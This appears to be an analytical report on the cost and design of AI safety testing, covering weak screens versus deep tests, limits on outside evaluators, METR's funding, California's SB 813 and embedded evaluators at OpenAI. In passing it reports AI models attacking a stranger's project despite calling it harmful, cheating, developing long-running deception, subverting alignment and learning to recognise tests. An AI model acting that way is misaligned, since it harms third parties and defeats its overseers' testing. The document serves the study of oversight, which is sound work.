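The weak screen looks cheaper only because it misses more of the dangerous models. A clean result from it is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that the property is present from 10% to only 6.9%. Some real screens may be this weak. For example, Mythos 5's output described attacking a stranger's project as harmful, but the model attacked it anyway.

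Repeating a weak screen on each new model doesn't necessarily help. If the screen had an independent 40% chance of catching the property in each release, it would have a 97% chance of catching it at least once in seven releases. But if the property is deception that takes a week to develop, a screen made of short conversations will miss it in all seven.

A lab can find this kind of blind spot by running deep tests on models that passed the screen. If 6.9% of those models have the property, finding one would take about 14 deep tests on average and cost about $7 million. A cheaper first step would be to train a model to misbehave in the relevant way and see whether the screen catches it, though such a model may be easier to catch than one that picked up the behaviour by accident.

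So some deep tests should run regardless of the screen results. The lab should choose these tests before it sees the results, because a clean screen makes it tempting to cancel an expensive test when a release is close.

### Choosing which deep tests to run

One way to rank the deep tests is by value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. It measures how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the person making it sees the test result first. A result that couldn't change the decision has no value for that decision.

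Suppose that releasing a model with the dangerous property would cause $100 million of harm, and that the lab could prevent it with $5 million of extra safeguards. Suppose too that the deep test is no longer perfect, and that it catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones.

A model that has passed the weak screen has a 6.9% chance of having the property, so the expected harm is $6.9 million. Without a deep test, the lab's best choice is to spend $5 million on the safeguards. With the test, the lab needs them only after a positive result, which has a 10.9% chance, so their expected cost falls to $0.54 million. There is also a 0.69% chance that the model has the property and the test misses it, which adds $0.69 million of expected harm. The total expected cost is therefore $1.23 million instead of $5 million, so the test is worth about $3.8 million.

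| Chance of the property before the deep test | Best choice without it | Value of the deep test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (passed the strong screen) | Release as it is | $0.26 million |
| 6.9% (passed the weak screen) | Add safeguards | $3.8 million |
| 60% (already looks dangerous) | Add safeguards | $0 |

At $500,000, the deep test is worth buying only in the middle case. In the last case, a clean result would still leave a 14% chance that the model has the property, so the lab would keep the safeguards. OpenAI may be in a similar position with Astra, whose biology risk it already treats as high. A laboratory trial would help its decision only if OpenAI might relax the safeguards after a good result.

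The harm figure is a guess, and people would disagree enormously about it for a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out what the lab learns about its screen from a deep test, which helps with every later model. Even so, it directs money towards dangers where the stakes are high, the screen is weak and the decision is still open. Testing for long-running deception fits those criteria better than running another round of refusal prompts.

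It also shows why a lab might skip a test that is worth running. If other people would bear $90 million of the $100 million in harm, a lab that counted only its own losses would value the test at about $78,000 after the weak screen and wouldn't pay $500,000 for it. Somebody else would have to pay for the test or require the lab to run it.

### How much outsiders can test

Outside testers could run some of the skipped tests, but the labs control their access to unreleased models. Axios reported that testers also face short deadlines, shared connections with usage caps, and rising computing bills.

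Suppose four groups equally share a connection that allows a million tokens a minute. In three days, the time Apollo Research had with Astra, each group could use about 1.1 billion tokens. That is enough for 21 hacking rollouts at the AI Security Institute's cap of 50 million tokens each. All 21 would cost less than $1,300 at the prices the institute paid, but a larger budget wouldn't help because the connection limits how many the group can run. If none of the 21 showed a particular failure, the group could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 13%.

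Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies don't have to let anyone in, so testers have to "stay on their good side". This explains the short deadlines and usage caps better than it explains why hard tests cost so much to build.

More time for testing just before release would still leave some problems undetected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

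METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment tied to a fixed period instead of a model release. For one month, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. A regular assessment like this doesn't depend on a screening test finding a problem first.

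### Who pays METR

METR runs mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it studies.

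An evaluator that relies on those tokens may go easy on the company that donates them. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for METR's inquiry into OpenAI's own agents. METR responds that independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep that research accurate. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

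This answer is fairly convincing on money. The credits were worth about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months, so METR could have paid for them itself. Paying for its own credits more often would be a cheap way to strengthen its independence.

Its dependence on access is a bigger problem, because money can't remove it. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The post still described how often the model cheated, so the review didn't keep out all the bad news, but readers can't tell whether it changed anything else.

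### What Europe and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to give evaluators adequate computing, staff and time, but doesn't set a budget. These are the right shortages to address, but the chapter's effect depends on what regulators accept as adequate. Some companies, including OpenAI in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, publish a summary of how they assess and reduce the largest risks under the Code.

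California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a system for approving "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which represents the bill's author, says that it takes effect on January 1 and calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, includes these rules:

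- The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for approval and the procedures for suspending it. The text sets no date for approving the first organisation.
- No developer has to hire one of these organisations in order to build or release a model.
- An organisation may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.
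- Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.
- In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

Amendments in August removed a proposed state commission and instructions to develop minimum safety standards from the bill. BSA, a software industry group that opposed the bill, welcomed the changes. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

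SB 813 could bring more money into outside testing, since a lab may want an audit on file in case someone sues. It is more permissive than METR's policy, which rules out payment from AI companies. But it gives evaluators no right to see a model before release or to have a minimum amount of computing or time, so a well-funded organisation with state approval could still get only three days of testing over a shared connection.

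### Sharing results, subsidies and working inside the lab

Outsiders could save money by sharing results. Hugging Face argues that labs, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, then publish a single score without the details others could use. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for those details and tools that convert results from popular testing software. By April 2026, its public collection had results from dozens of contributors.

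The savings could be large. The 21,730 rollouts by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens and a judge model cost $5 per million tokens, a researcher with access to the transcripts could have the model check them all for deception for about $2,200.

Hugging Face also says that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Hugging Face's own figures show that dropping uninformative tasks can already cut costs by at least half. Sharing results does have an advantage for tests that involve training models, because nobody knows how to shrink those in general.

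Sharing results helps least with the tests that labs skip, because there are none to share. It also can't replace access to an unreleased model. If published transcripts end up in training data, later models may learn to recognise the test, so a safety tester might share transcripts only with approved researchers.

Subsidised computing would help universities most. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000. Labs could give credits to an independent fund that chooses which researchers receive them, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they test for computing. Credits would do little for a group limited mainly by a usage cap.

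Embedded evaluators get more direct access by working inside the lab. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment, or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use. At 160 hours a month each and $200 an hour, their time would be worth about $770,000. That is expensive compared with an automated audit, but the evaluators can study real training and real work without having to simulate them.

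In a second pilot, staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well its internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If they find that a cheap screening test misses most cases, OpenAI will know where it needs a more thorough one. This is probably one of the best uses of a small outside budget, because one finding could improve the testing of many later models.

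Both pilots depend on OpenAI's permission and appear to give less access than Sam Altman had pledged, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also noted. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers should at least be able to judge how much to rely on its conclusions.

### Taking computing from customers or from research

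If labs do more safety work, they have to decide where the extra computing will come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a single lab. At the start, 50% of the lab's computing goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can move computing to safety from either of the other two uses, and wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as far as possible without cutting service to customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

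The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

**rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)**

If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, safety's share of the computing can rise from 5% to 14.8%. By this formula, nearly tripling safety's computing speeds up learning by only about 36%. Using more of it early works better, because the knowledge gained protects against more of the danger to come. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic version.

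Whether customers or research should give up the computing depends on how computing will be divided once the research is finished. Slowing research delays the day when its chips become free for customers. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of all computing, that delay is a bigger loss than taking computing from them now. Below that level, research is the better source. Research is also the better source if it already uses more than about 64% of computing. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would put the lab above this second threshold.

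These figures follow from assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the starting shares. The model also assumes that a regulator can see and control how the lab uses its chips, although it can be hard to tell safety research from capability research.

The model covers all safety research, which a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), defines to include testing and evaluation. It therefore doesn't show how much of the extra computing a lab should use for tests. It also has no separate limit on expert staff, which large labs seem to lack most. But Gan finds that when more safety progress happens without dedicated computing, extra chips help less and slowing research becomes more attractive, because it gives that progress more time. The same should apply if expert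 staff are the main constraint, since more chips won't help them read transcripts or design tests much faster, while a slower release schedule would give them more time with each model.
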